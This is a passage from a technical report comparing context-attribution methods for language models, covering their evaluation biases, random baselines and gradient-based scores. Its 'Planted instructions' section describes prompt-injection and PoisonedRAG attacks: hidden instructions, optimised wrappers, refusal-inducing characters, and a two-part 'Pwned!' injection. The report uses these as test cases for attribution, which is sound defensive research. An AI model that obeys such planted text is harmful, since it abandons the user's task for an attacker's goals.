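The guarantee no longer holds at k = 2. Suppose the duplicate context also contains a third sentence, whose deletion lowers the log-probability by 0.1. Leave-one-out ranks that sentence first and gives both copies a score of zero. Its top two sentences therefore include only one of the copies, and deleting them lowers the log-probability by about 0.1. A surrogate fitted to random masks ranks the two copies first. Deleting only its top sentence (k = 1) leaves the log-probability unchanged, but deleting its top two (k = 2) lowers it by 3.9.

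The LDS favours surrogates like ContextCite's because they are fitted to random masks, and the LDS also uses random masks. The test masks are new, so a method can't score well by memorising results, but a high score still depends on accuracy for contexts with many sentences missing. If each test mask removed just one sentence, leave-one-out would rank all the results correctly and have an LDS of 1.

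Measuring average precision against leave-one-out scores favours methods that approximate leave-one-out. When a prompt contains two copies of a sentence, leave-one-out counts neither as highly contributive, so a method that ranks both first gets no credit for finding them.

Trinh and colleagues point out the first two of these biases and report both kinds of test for the same methods. The table shows their HotpotQA results for ContextCite and AttriBoT, which is Liu and colleagues' approximation of leave-one-out.

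| Model | Top-1 drop, ContextCite | Top-1 drop, AttriBoT | LDS, ContextCite | LDS, AttriBoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 | 23.3 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.2 | 92.2 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.5 | 27.0 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

ContextCite has the higher LDS on all three models. AttriBoT has the larger top-1 drop on both Qwen models, but not on Llama. The Llama result is odd because AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and exact leave-one-out can't have the smaller top-1 drop when both methods are tested on the same responses and sentences. Either AttriBoT's shortcuts often missed the most influential sentence, or the two methods were not run under the same conditions.

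Removal tests are still useful despite these biases. If a user wants to know what would happen if one sentence were missing, the top-1 drop measures exactly that, and leave-one-out does best because it measures the same effect directly. A removal test can show how accurately a method estimates the effect of a given kind of deletion, but not that this kind of deletion is the right way to define importance.

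This also explains how two papers can each report favorable results against the other's method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite with only 32 masks consistently matches or outperforms leave-one-out and their other baselines. Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT reproduces leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite while using far less compute. The first result uses top-k drops and the LDS, while the second uses average precision against leave-one-out, so the two don't contradict each other and can't be combined into one ranking.

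Even results on the same measure are hard to compare across papers. A log-probability drop tends to grow with the length of the text being explained, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues compute it for one sentence of the response at a time. An LDS depends on how many sentences the test masks remove. Comparisons are safest when the methods are run on the same model, responses and units, and remove text in the same way. The most informative result in such a comparison is a good score on a test that favours a competitor. The LDS favours ContextCite, so AttriBoT's score of 0.85 on Qwen3-8B, against 0.87 for ContextCite, is better evidence for AttriBoT than its larger top-1 drop.

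### Why compare with random scores?

Deleting text usually makes the old response less likely, even if one chooses the text at random. Suppose a prompt has twenty sentences, and deleting the five that a method ranks highest lowers the response's log-probability by 2.0. If deleting five random sentences lowers it by 1.9, the method's ranking is only slightly better than a random choice.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, build this comparison into the test. They studied scores for single tokens in classification tasks. For each text, they keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove or replace the rest, and compute how much of the original prediction survives:

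retention = (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. They then repeat this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. If the chosen words retain more than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. Random scores should have a win rate of about 50%.

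The p-value is one plus the number of random sets that do at least as well, all divided by 51. A win rate of 92% gives 5/51, or about 0.10, so even this result is weak evidence for a single text. Basu and Chakraborty therefore use 500 texts per dataset. They also compute confidence intervals by resampling and apply the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among many tests.

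They tested attention and gradient scores on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets, which makes 56 combinations. When they deleted the other tokens, 18 combinations had a win rate below 50%, which they call "anti-faithful". That label is too strong for some of the 18, because six are within three points of 50%, and with 500 texts, random scores would typically give an average win rate within 2.6 points of 50%. The lowest, at 29.5%, is clearly worse than random.

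Raw scores can be very misleading. In a separate comparison, Basu and Chakraborty applied ERASER's measures and their own to the reasoning steps of ten models. The results for comprehensiveness conflicted in 44% of cases, and in 92% of those conflicts only ERASER's result was positive. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the raw comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%, so most random selections did at least as well.

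### How the verdict depends on the way of removing text

Basu and Chakraborty ran each test both by deleting the unwanted tokens and by retrieval infill, which replaces them with tokens from other texts in the same dataset, excluding tokens that indicate a label. In the film-review example, infill lowers retention from 0.79 to 0.39 and the win rate from 92% to 68%.

They count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence. For attention scores, switching from deletion to infill changed the verdict in 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The largest change was for Llama-3.2-3B on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. Qwen2.5-7B's two win rates on that dataset were almost the same, at 77.3% and 77.5%. On the datasets of short texts, the median gap between deletion and infill was 1.7 points. The choice therefore often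 has little effect, but one can't tell in advance when the effect will be large.

The direction of the gap also varies. Infill usually gave higher win rates on long film reviews, where deletion leaves a long string of disconnected words. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating a disagreement as uncertainty about the scores. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both operations here discard 80% of the text.

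When whole sentences are removed, the out-of-distribution objection applies mainly to sufficiency tests, because keeping only the top three of 98 sentences removes nearly all of the context.

The random comparison is easy to adapt to sentences. One deletes the method's top k sentences, then deletes 50 random sets of k sentences, and counts how often the method's choice causes the larger drop. This takes 51 runs per response, more than ContextCite needs to compute its scores with 32 masks. That is practical in a benchmark but a lot for checking one answer.

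### Evidence that people marked

Some datasets list the text that human annotators considered necessary for the answer. Comparing scores with these annotations doesn't favour any method of removing text, because the annotators never ran the model. However, the annotations identify the text that supports the answer, which may not be the text that influenced the model.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's fast approximations stayed closer to the human annotations than to the model's exact scores, which they were meant to approximate. An approximation can evidently become less accurate about the model and still pick out sentences that look right to people.

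Basu and Chakraborty compared the two standards on e-SNLI, whose annotators marked the decisive words. For three models, they found no correlation between how much the top-scoring tokens overlapped with the marked words and how well those tokens did in the random comparison (all correlations were below 0.04 in size). With about 400 texts per model, they can't rule out correlations below roughly 0.14. This result is for tokens, and a whole sentence that contains the answer is more likely to satisfy both standards.

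The standards also differ when the model already knows the answer. Trinh and colleagues trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave each model questions with six relevant passages, three from that collection and three from texts it had not been trained on, and compared the scores before and after the training. The scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and *TracLLM*'s method shifted lower. Trinh and colleagues consider this a failure, because the passages support the answers as well as before. Under the contributive definition, one should expect the scores to fall.

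Trinh and colleagues also compared the order of the passages before and after training, using a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and is 1 for identical orders. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, while two random orders of six passages would average about 0.33. If the order had changed because the model relied less on the passages it had learned, the scores should help to identify those passages. When they tried this, the best method was right about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the changes in rank don't seem to follow what the model learned, and some of them may be noise.

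### Planted instructions

One can also create a case in which the cause is known, such as a prompt injection attack. Someone hides an instruction in a document, and the model follows it instead of answering the user's question properly. If the attack works, the sentence with the hidden instruction should have the highest score.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on three such attacks.

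| Planted text | Model | Cases | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instructions | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Characters optimised to make the model refuse | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| An instruction inside an optimised wrapper (Neural Exec) | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% |

They summarise this as more than 95% of the time. That figure holds for all the cases together because two thirds of them come from the Neural Exec attack, but it does not hold for the two smaller sets. For the handwritten instructions, the planted sentence was always among the top three.

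In one failure, the planted instruction told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player. The model wrote a mostly normal answer with a wrong reference to 10-ball, so the real article still explained most of the text. In another, the model refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence in the article about a protester who set himself on fire. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the model refused to discuss this sentence even without the planted characters. This case counts as an error in the experiment, but ContextCite may well have found the real cause of the refusal.

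*TracLLM* made the task harder by planting the same instruction five times in documents that average more than 10,000 words. A second experiment used PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds five false passages per question to the collection a system retrieves documents from. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives precision, the share of the reported passages that were malicious. Each range covers three datasets.

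| Method | Instruction planted five times | Five false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17–0.21 | 0.24–0.34 |
| ContextCite, 500 masks | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94–0.98 | 0.75–0.87 |

Leave-one-out does badly because it deletes one copy at a time, leaving the other four. It still beats guessing in the first experiment, where only about one passage in twenty was malicious. ContextCite can detect the copies only through masks that remove all five, which is one mask in 32. Its 500 masks include about 16 of these, but a set of 32 masks would include only one on average. The result therefore confirms that a surrogate can find duplicated evidence, but not that it can do so with the small number of masks that makes ContextCite attractive.

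The last row comes from a simple method that gives the model one passage at a time, with no other context, and measures the probability of the response. It does well here because each planted copy is enough to produce the wrong answer. It should fail on another attack described in the same paper, where one passage states that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and another tells the model to output Bob's favourite phrase. Neither passage produces the output alone. So planted-text tests are biased too, because repeating an instruction favours methods that test whether a single passage is sufficient.

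*AttnTrace* (2025) used a similar design, with planted instructions in long documents and five false texts per question. Sharing a design has made results easier to compare, but has concentrated the evidence on strong, obvious causes. Researchers usually keep only attacks that succeed, which selects for text with a large effect. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' second attack, only about 2% of 1,000 attempts succeeded. A method that finds sentences with large effects may still miss one that only makes an existing answer somewhat more likely.

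In ordinary prompts, influence can also be spread over many sentences, as when a model summarizes a document. A method that ranks one dominant sentence first may still fail to rank ten moderately important ones correctly. One could test this with planted text too, by splitting a false claim over several sentences, repeating it two, five or ten times, or weakening it from an instruction to a hint, and recording when each method stops finding it.

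### Do the scores help with checking and correcting answers?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested whether the scores are useful, in two experiments with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. In the first, the model checked its own answers. The researchers turned each question and answer into a statement, found the top-scoring sentences with 256 masks, and showed the model only those sentences (or, for HotpotQA, the full short document around each one). They then asked the model whether the statement followed from this text, and used its probability of answering "yes" as a confidence score.

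They measured the result by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was substantially higher than when the model checked the statement against the entire context. In the footbridge example, the model would get only s2 and the question of whether the town replaced the bridge in 1974. Without the other sentences, it is more likely to take into account that the council ran out of money.

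In the second experiment, the model answered the question again using only the top-scoring sentences. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, rose when the model was given the top 2 to 16 sentences on HotpotQA and the top 8 to 128 on Natural Questions.

Pruning can help even though it keeps the sentences that led to the original mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The model may have used the wrong sentences, in which case pruning keeps them and the error remains, or it may have misread the right sentences because of irrelevant text nearby, which pruning removes. The improvement suggests that such misreading was common enough to matter.

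Both experiments compare the selected sentences with the full context, so they show that selecting sentences this way helps, but not that contributive scores are needed to get the benefit. A search for sentences similar to the question needs little compute and might help as much. The results also date from 2024 and come from one small model. Selecting sentences would help less with a newer model that is less easily distracted in long contexts.

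Trinh and colleagues later reported utility scores, which also test pruning, and their results were less favourable. A utility above 1 would mean that the model answered more accurately from the selected passages than from the full context. ContextCite's top three of six passages scored 0.63, 0.67 and 0.78 on the three models, and no method exceeded 1.00. The contexts probably explain much of the difference. Trinh and colleagues had chosen all six passages for their relevance, so pruning removed useful information, whereas most of a Wikipedia article in Natural Questions is irrelevant to the question. Pruning is therefore more promising for long, unfiltered documents than for a few passages that a good retrieval system has already selected.

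## How do gradient methods compare with ablation?

A gradient method estimates the effect of removing a sentence without removing it. It measures how quickly the response's probability changes when the numbers that represent the sentence change very slightly, then extrapolates to full removal. The estimate is good if the probability would keep changing at roughly the same rate all the way to full removal, and can be badly wrong otherwise.

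### From a small change to a removal

Let xt be the embedding of token t, and let F be the quantity to explain, such as the response's probability, log-probability or log-odds. The gradient ∇tF is a vector in which each entry gives the rate at which F changes as the matching entry of xt increases. A single backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the model's output back to its input, computes these vectors for every token in the context.

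To estimate a removal, one first has to choose what takes the sentence's place. This is the baseline x′, for example a vector of zeros for each of the sentence's tokens. Now let a number w move the sentence from the baseline (w = 0) to its real embeddings (w = 1):

xt(w) = x′t + w (xt − x′t)

At w = 1, F changes at the rate Σ ∇tF · (xt − x′t), where the sum runs over the sentence's tokens. If F follows a straight line between w = 0 and w = 1, this rate equals the full difference between having the sentence and not having it. Otherwise it is only the first-order term of a Taylor series:

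F(sentence present) − F(sentence at baseline) ≈ Σ ∇tF · (xt − x′t)

With zeros as the baseline, each term becomes ∇tF · xt, and the method is called gradient times input.

Gradient times input estimates the effect of replacing a sentence with a blank, not of deleting it. Deletion shortens the text and moves the later sentences, which a gradual change to the embeddings cannot do. The gradient score can therefore differ from the deletion score even when the extrapolation is perfect.

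The gradient norm needs no baseline, because it measures only the size of the gradient vector. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the ℓ2 norm measures the largest change in the output that a small shift of fixed size in the token's embedding could cause, in any direction. The shift that represents removing the sentence may be in a quite different direction from the one that causes the largest change, so the norm measures sensitivity and doesn't estimate the effect of any particular removal.

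### From token values to a sentence score

Gradient times input gives each token a positive or negative value, and a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' values. If one word raises the log-odds by 0.3 and another lowers them by 0.3, the sentence scores zero, which is also the first-order estimate of the effect of removing both words together.

A gradient norm is never negative, so it can't show whether a sentence made the answer more or less likely. In the footbridge example, the sentence about flood damage in 1982 makes the wrong answer "1974" less likely, and leave-one-out gives that sentence a score of −0.18. A gradient norm gives it a positive score, as it does for the sentence that produced the answer.

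Summed norms also favour long sentences, because every token adds to the total. Suppose an irrelevant sentence has 40 tokens with a norm of 0.01 each, for a total of 0.40. A relevant sentence has ten tokens, one with a norm of 0.25 and the others with 0.01 each, for a total of 0.34, so the irrelevant sentence ranks first. Dividing by the number of tokens fixes this case, but it can rank a long sentence too low if it contains one decisive word.

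### What happens when the model is already confident

Suppose an answer's probability depends on one sentence through the logistic function

p(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 10w))

The probability is 0.998 with the sentence and 0.018 without it, so removing the sentence lowers it by 0.98. The slope at w = 1, where the sentence is fully present, is 10 × p × (1 − p), or about 0.025, so the gradient underestimates the effect by more than 97%. This happens because the curve is almost flat at w = 1, where the gradient is measured, and steepest near w = 0.4. Researchers call this saturation. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses gradients to choose tokens for steering a model's behaviour, lists it among the weaknesses of plain gradients.

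The gradient also underestimates the drop in log-probability, again predicting 0.025 when removing the sentence lowers it by 4.0. The log-odds are −4 + 10w, which is linear in w, so the gradient predicts their drop of 10 exactly.

Changing the scale corrects the size of the scores but not always their order. For a one-token answer, moving from log-probability to log-odds multiplies every sentence's gradient by the same factor, 1/(1 − p), so the ranking stays the same. Saturation of this kind therefore can't explain a wrong ranking.

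Longer responses are different because the gradient of the total log-probability weights each response token's log-odds by 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so tokens with probability near 1 hardly count. Suppose the response contains "1974" with probability 0.998, which s2 affects as in the formula above, and "town" with probability 0.5. The irrelevant sentence about the Saturday market raises the log-odds of "town" by 0.2.

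| Sentence removed | Actual drop in log-probability | Gradient's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| s2, the council's plan | 4.0 | 0.025 |
| s4, the Saturday market | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The gradient ranks the sentence about the market above the sentence that supplied the date. Using the log-odds of the whole response doesn't change this ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor. Taking the gradient of the log-odds of the token "1974" alone, or of the sum of the separate tokens' log-odds, avoids the problem.

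### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Their method measures the gradient at many points between the baseline and the real input, and averages the results. For a sentence si, the score is

IG(si) = Σ (xt − x′t) · ∫ ∇tF( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

where the sum runs over the tokens of si, the integral runs from α = 0 to α = 1, and the whole context moves together from its baseline to its real embeddings. In the logistic example, this average includes the steep part of the curve, so integrated gradients recover the full drop of 0.98.

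The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ IG(si) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness holds because the terms inside the integral, added over all sentences, are the rate at which F changes along the path, and integrating that rate gives the total change. It doesn't guarantee that a single sentence's score equals the effect of removing that sentence.

The two invented contexts about the footbridge's opening date show the difference. In the duplicate case either sentence is enough for the answer, while in the joint case the answer requires both. If partly present sentences combine in the simplest way that matches the four measured values, the log-odds are −4 + 6(w1 + w2 − w1w2) in the duplicate case and −4 + 6w1w2 in the joint case.

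| Score of each sentence | Duplicate case | Joint case |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the full context | 0 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

The plain gradient fails in the same cases as leave-one-out, even though the scores are log-odds and the output hasn't saturated. Integrated gradients detect the duplicated evidence but, like Shapley values, can't distinguish the two cases. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that this kind of averaging gives the Shapley value for any number of players, as long as partial presence blends in this way. Shrinking a language model's embeddings may not produce that blend, so integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ in practice.

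### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the real input and a baseline, so a poor baseline gives a poor explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that the choice of baseline matters more than the algorithm. Earlier implementations use an embedding of zeros or the embedding of the padding token used to fill up short texts, but models never learned to treat either as missing information. The paper adds that training a model to predict the next token doesn't provide a better baseline.

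The objection that ablation gives the model out-of-distribution inputs applies even more strongly to integrated gradients, because the points between a zero vector and a real embedding don't correspond to any text.

F can also change unevenly along the path. Llama models, for example, rescale each token's vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, so a word's embedding at a tenth of its normal length gives that layer almost the same input as the full embedding. Much of the change in F may then happen very close to zero, where a calculation with 16 evenly spaced steps has only one or two points. Comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′), which takes only two forward passes to compute, can reveal this problem. A large gap means the calculation needs more steps. Even if the gap is small, the baseline may still be a poor choice.

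### Noise

Gradients in deep networks can also change sharply between almost identical inputs. Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 as a sentence goes from absent to present, with a ripple of height 0.02 that repeats about 32 times along the way. The ripple barely affects the result of removing the sentence, but it makes the slope swing between −3 and 5, so the gradient at any one point is a poor estimate of the total change.

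SmoothGrad reduces this noise by adding small random changes to the embeddings, computing the gradient for each copy, and averaging the results. Integrated gradients also average gradients over many points. *GrAInS* compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable for language models and for models that also process images. The purpose of *GrAInS* was to find tokens useful for steering, so this is only indirect evidence about how well the scores predict the effects of deletions.

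### The 2024 benchmark

Cohen-Wang and colleagues included gradients among the rival methods when they tested ContextCite in 2024. They took up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, and generated responses with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The contexts had on average 166, 42 and 32 sentences. They scored the context separately for each sentence of the response, and compared ContextCite, with 32, 64, 128 or 256 masks, against four other methods:

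- leave-one-out;
- the ℓ1 norm of the gradient of the response's log-probability, over all tokens in a context sentence;
- attention weights, averaged over all heads and layers and added up over the sentence;
- the similarity between embeddings of the context sentence and the generated statement.

The ContextCite paper measured how much the log-probability dropped after deleting the top one, three or five sentences. It also reported the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests how well a method's scores predict which random deletions have larger effects. With only 32 random deletions, ContextCite consistently matched or outperformed all four methods it was compared with. Attention came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works well on one model may not work on another.

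Further tests added Mistral-7B and the MS MARCO dataset, with the same overall result. They also compared the ℓ1 norm with two other gradient methods. The ℓ2 norm did slightly worse, and so did gradient times input, which is surprising because gradient times input tries to estimate the effect of removal and keeps its sign. This suggests that the error from extrapolating all the way to an embedding of zeros outweighs the benefit of keeping the sign, and that a crude measure of sensitivity is safer.

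This benchmark is good evidence against using a plain gradient norm to predict the effect of deletions, but much weaker evidence against gradients in general. A method can raise its LDS by giving negative scores to sentences that make the response less likely, which a norm can't do. The LDS also favours surrogates fitted to randomly masked prompts, which are far from the full prompt where the gradient is computed. ContextCite's surrogate predicts log-odds, while the gradient baseline used the log-probability of a whole statement and so gave little weight to the tokens the model gave the highest probability. The benchmark also didn't include integrated gradients.

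### Stronger scores from a single backward pass

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues also use the gradient norm, but their Semantic Scope applies it to the raw score that the model gives one chosen token, before scores are converted to probabilities. In one demonstration with Llama-3.2 1B, the method traced the prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South". The raw score doesn't flatten out as the probability nears 1, but it leaves out the competing tokens, whose scores may rise at the same time.

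Their Fisher Scope looks at the whole distribution over the next token, as ARC-JSD does by ablation. An ordinary gradient can't do this. The divergence between the original and altered distributions is zero when nothing has changed, and zero is its minimum, so its slope there is zero for every token. Fisher Scope therefore uses the curvature. For a small shift δ in a token's embedding,

KL ≈ ½ δᵀ Jᵀ M J δ

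where J describes how the shift changes the model's final internal vector, and M describes how strongly the output distribution reacts to changes in that vector. The method keeps only the direction in which the distribution reacts most, and one backward pass is enough to measure each token's effect along it. A third version, Temperature Scope, measures which tokens make the model more or less certain.

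Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope were tested by ablating tokens in six models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. The tasks were translation and LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a passage. The two scores significantly outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The choice of what to differentiate therefore matters a good deal, and a weak result for the plain gradient norm doesn't rule out better results from a single backward pass. However, the comparison was with other gradient methods, so it doesn't show that these scores are as accurate as ablation. The scores are also norms, so they have no sign.

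### Keeping the amount of text equal

Tests of gradient scores can go wrong if they keep more text for some methods than for others. Huang and Chan (2026) found this problem in two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Both measures scale each token's score to between 0 and 1 and use it as a probability. Soft-NS keeps the token's embedding with that probability and otherwise sets it to zero, while Soft-NC is more likely to remove tokens with higher scores.

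Let D be the distance between the model's next-token distribution on the full text and on the altered text, and D0 the distance when all embeddings are zero. Then

Soft-NS = max(0, D0 − D) / D0, when the test keeps high-scoring tokens

Soft-NC = D / D0, when the test removes them

Higher is better for both metrics. But Soft-NS keeps more words when a method gives everything a high score, so such a method does well on it regardless of which words matter. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews.

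| Method | Words kept, on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Gradient norm (saliency) | 21 | 0.087 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Value Zeroing is an ablation method that sets token representations to zero one at a time. Random scores beat both gradients and ablation by this measure, but only because they kept about four to ten times as many words.

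Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to the same power, chosen so that the average survival probability equals a fixed target π. For example, the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.35. Raising them to the power 0.58 gives 0.88, 0.59, 0.26 and 0.26, which average 0.50. The tokens keep the same ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. These are the π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC measures.

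They also propose a new gradient method, Grad-ELLM. In an attention layer, each token i supplies a value vector vi, and the layer adds these vectors up with weights λi. Grad-ELLM gives the token the score

max(0, Σ wc λi vic)

where the sum runs over the entries c of the vector, and wc is the gradient of the next token's raw score with respect to entry c of the layer's output. In effect, this is gradient times input applied to what a token contributes to the layer instead of to its embedding. The method adds these scores up over several layers. It discards negative influence, so it can't identify a sentence that made the answer less likely.

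Grad-ELLM had the best average π-Soft-NC on both smaller models across three classification and two text-generation datasets. It averaged 0.919 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.520 on Mistral-7B, against 0.887 and 0.517 for the next best method. Its lead on Llama comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing leads on Llama with an average of 0.57, against 0.55 for Grad-ELLM. Grad-ELLM also benefited from tuning, because Huang and Chan chose its number of layers for each model and dataset from its results on the same measures, while most of the other methods ran with default settings. No method clearly won on π-Soft-NS.

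Equalising the amount of text doesn't remove every bias. The test sets embeddings to zero, and gradient times input estimates the effect of doing that, so the test is more favourable to gradients than the deletion tests in ContextCite's benchmark. Even so, both gradient methods did worse than random scores on Llama-3.1-70B, where the average π-Soft-NC was 0.377 for random scores, 0.372 for gradient times input and 0.366 for integrated gradients.

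### A case where gradients win

Huang and Chan also ran an ordinary deletion test, removing the highest-scoring tokens in steps of 5% and recording how often the model changed its answer. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Model and dataset | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients | Value Zeroing | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDb reviews | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
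| Llama, SST-2 reviews | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Mistral, IMDb reviews | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Mistral, SST-2 reviews | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On film reviews, ablation did clearly better than the gradient methods, whose scores were about as good as random ones. On BoolQ, both gradient methods did better than ablation on both models. They also did better on BoolQ in the reverse test, where you start with no tokens and add back the highest-scoring ones. BoolQ is the most relevant of the three datasets to this report, because the model has to answer a question from a passage.

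One possible explanation is that Value Zeroing changes only one token at a time. A passage usually uses several words to express a fact, and the model can often infer a missing word from the others, so each word alone seems unimportant. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink when ablation removes whole sentences. The result is still a clear counterexample to the claim that ablation always better predicts the effect of removing text.

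Integrated gradients did no better than the plain norm on BoolQ, despite their stronger theoretical basis. They used 16 steps and the library's default settings, so the choice of baseline may have hurt their performance.

### Averaging over every possible replacement

Both gradient methods and ordinary ablation have to choose something to put in a missing token's place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid this choice by averaging over the model's entire vocabulary. Their score for the token at position m is

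A(m) = log [ p(R | full prompt) / Σ p(R | prompt with token u at m) × B(u) ]

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary, and B(u) is the probability that u would stand in that position, given the rest of the prompt. This is an exact form of the marginalisation that other researchers approximate with sampled replacements.

A language model normally computes a token's probability only from the text before it, so the method uses Bayes' rule to obtain B(u). It multiplies the probability of u after the earlier text by the probability of the later prompt text after u, then divides by the sum of these products for every token in the vocabulary.

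The score is positive if the actual token made the response more likely than a typical replacement would, and negative if less likely. In one example, a prompt began with the label "Passage" and asked about the launch of the Cassini space probe, and Llama-3.2-1B gave a confused answer. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave more probability to a token that would have spelled something like "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent. A gradient norm could have shown that the model was sensitive to the label, but not that the label made the response less likely or what to try instead.

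A token that the rest of the prompt makes easy to predict scores close to zero, because nearly all of the probability B goes to the token itself. So the method has the same difficulty with repeated information as leave-one-out.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their score with gradient times input, Gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at points between baselines and the real input), LIME, occlusion and ReAGent (which tries plausible replacement tokens). They used six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, seven short prompts and four tests of faithfulness. Their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases.

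Seven prompts are too few to rank six methods, and results described as "close" could include many small losses. The deletion test also replaces tokens instead of deleting them, which suits a score based on replacements. The work is mainly valuable for its definition, which offers a principled way to avoid an arbitrary baseline. The definition is hard to extend to sentences because the probabilities of all possible sentences can't be added up, so one would have to sample a few.

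### How closely do integrated gradients follow real ablations?

The most direct test is to compute integrated gradients and then run the ablations they are supposed to predict. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They trained a small network to edit a model's internal vectors at a middle layer, so that a prompt without a certain suggestion would have the same effect on a fixed response as a prompt with it, or the reverse. They scored the edit at each token using integrated gradients with 16 steps, then switched off selected edits one at a time and measured the effect.

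They compared ten edits in each text: the five with the largest scores and five random ones. The table gives the median rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects.

| Model | Integrated gradients | Size of the edit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Integrated gradients predict the effects of real ablations fairly well, but the size of each edit alone gives much of that accuracy, especially on the DeepSeek model. The selection also raises the accuracy, because the five largest scores are easier to distinguish from random ones than from scores close to them.

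These conditions suit integrated gradients unusually well, because the baseline of "no edit" is the model's normal operation rather than an artificial blank, and the ablation sets an edit to exactly this baseline. Sentences have a less natural baseline, and deleting one does more than remove its content, so the correlations may well be lower.

### What a fair comparison would need

Much of the evidence for stronger gradient methods comes from scoring individual tokens. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score whole sentences, but they compare ways of combining influence across a long response and leave out surrogate methods such as ContextCite. Token results may not hold for sentences, because adding up token scores can reduce noise but can also let it accumulate in long sentences.

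A fair test would use integrated gradients and ContextCite to explain the same quantity, preferably the log-odds of the few tokens that carry the answer. It would keep the sign when adding up token scores. It would also try several baselines for integrated gradients and check completeness for each, since one failed baseline can make the method look bad.

The comparison should also use more than one kind of removal, because each kind favours some methods. Testing both deletion and replacement with the gradient method's baseline would distinguish two sources of error. If integrated gradients predict the effect of replacing a sentence but not of deleting it, the error comes from the baseline. If they predict neither, it more likely comes from interactions between sentences or too few integration steps.

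The random comparison should remove about as many tokens as the method being tested, not just as many sentences. Otherwise, a gradient norm could beat random selection merely by choosing long sentences. The methods should also get similar amounts of computation, because integrated gradients with 16 steps takes 16 forward and 16 backward passes, while a gradient norm takes one of each.

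## What do these methods cost in a long context, and how is the cost cut?

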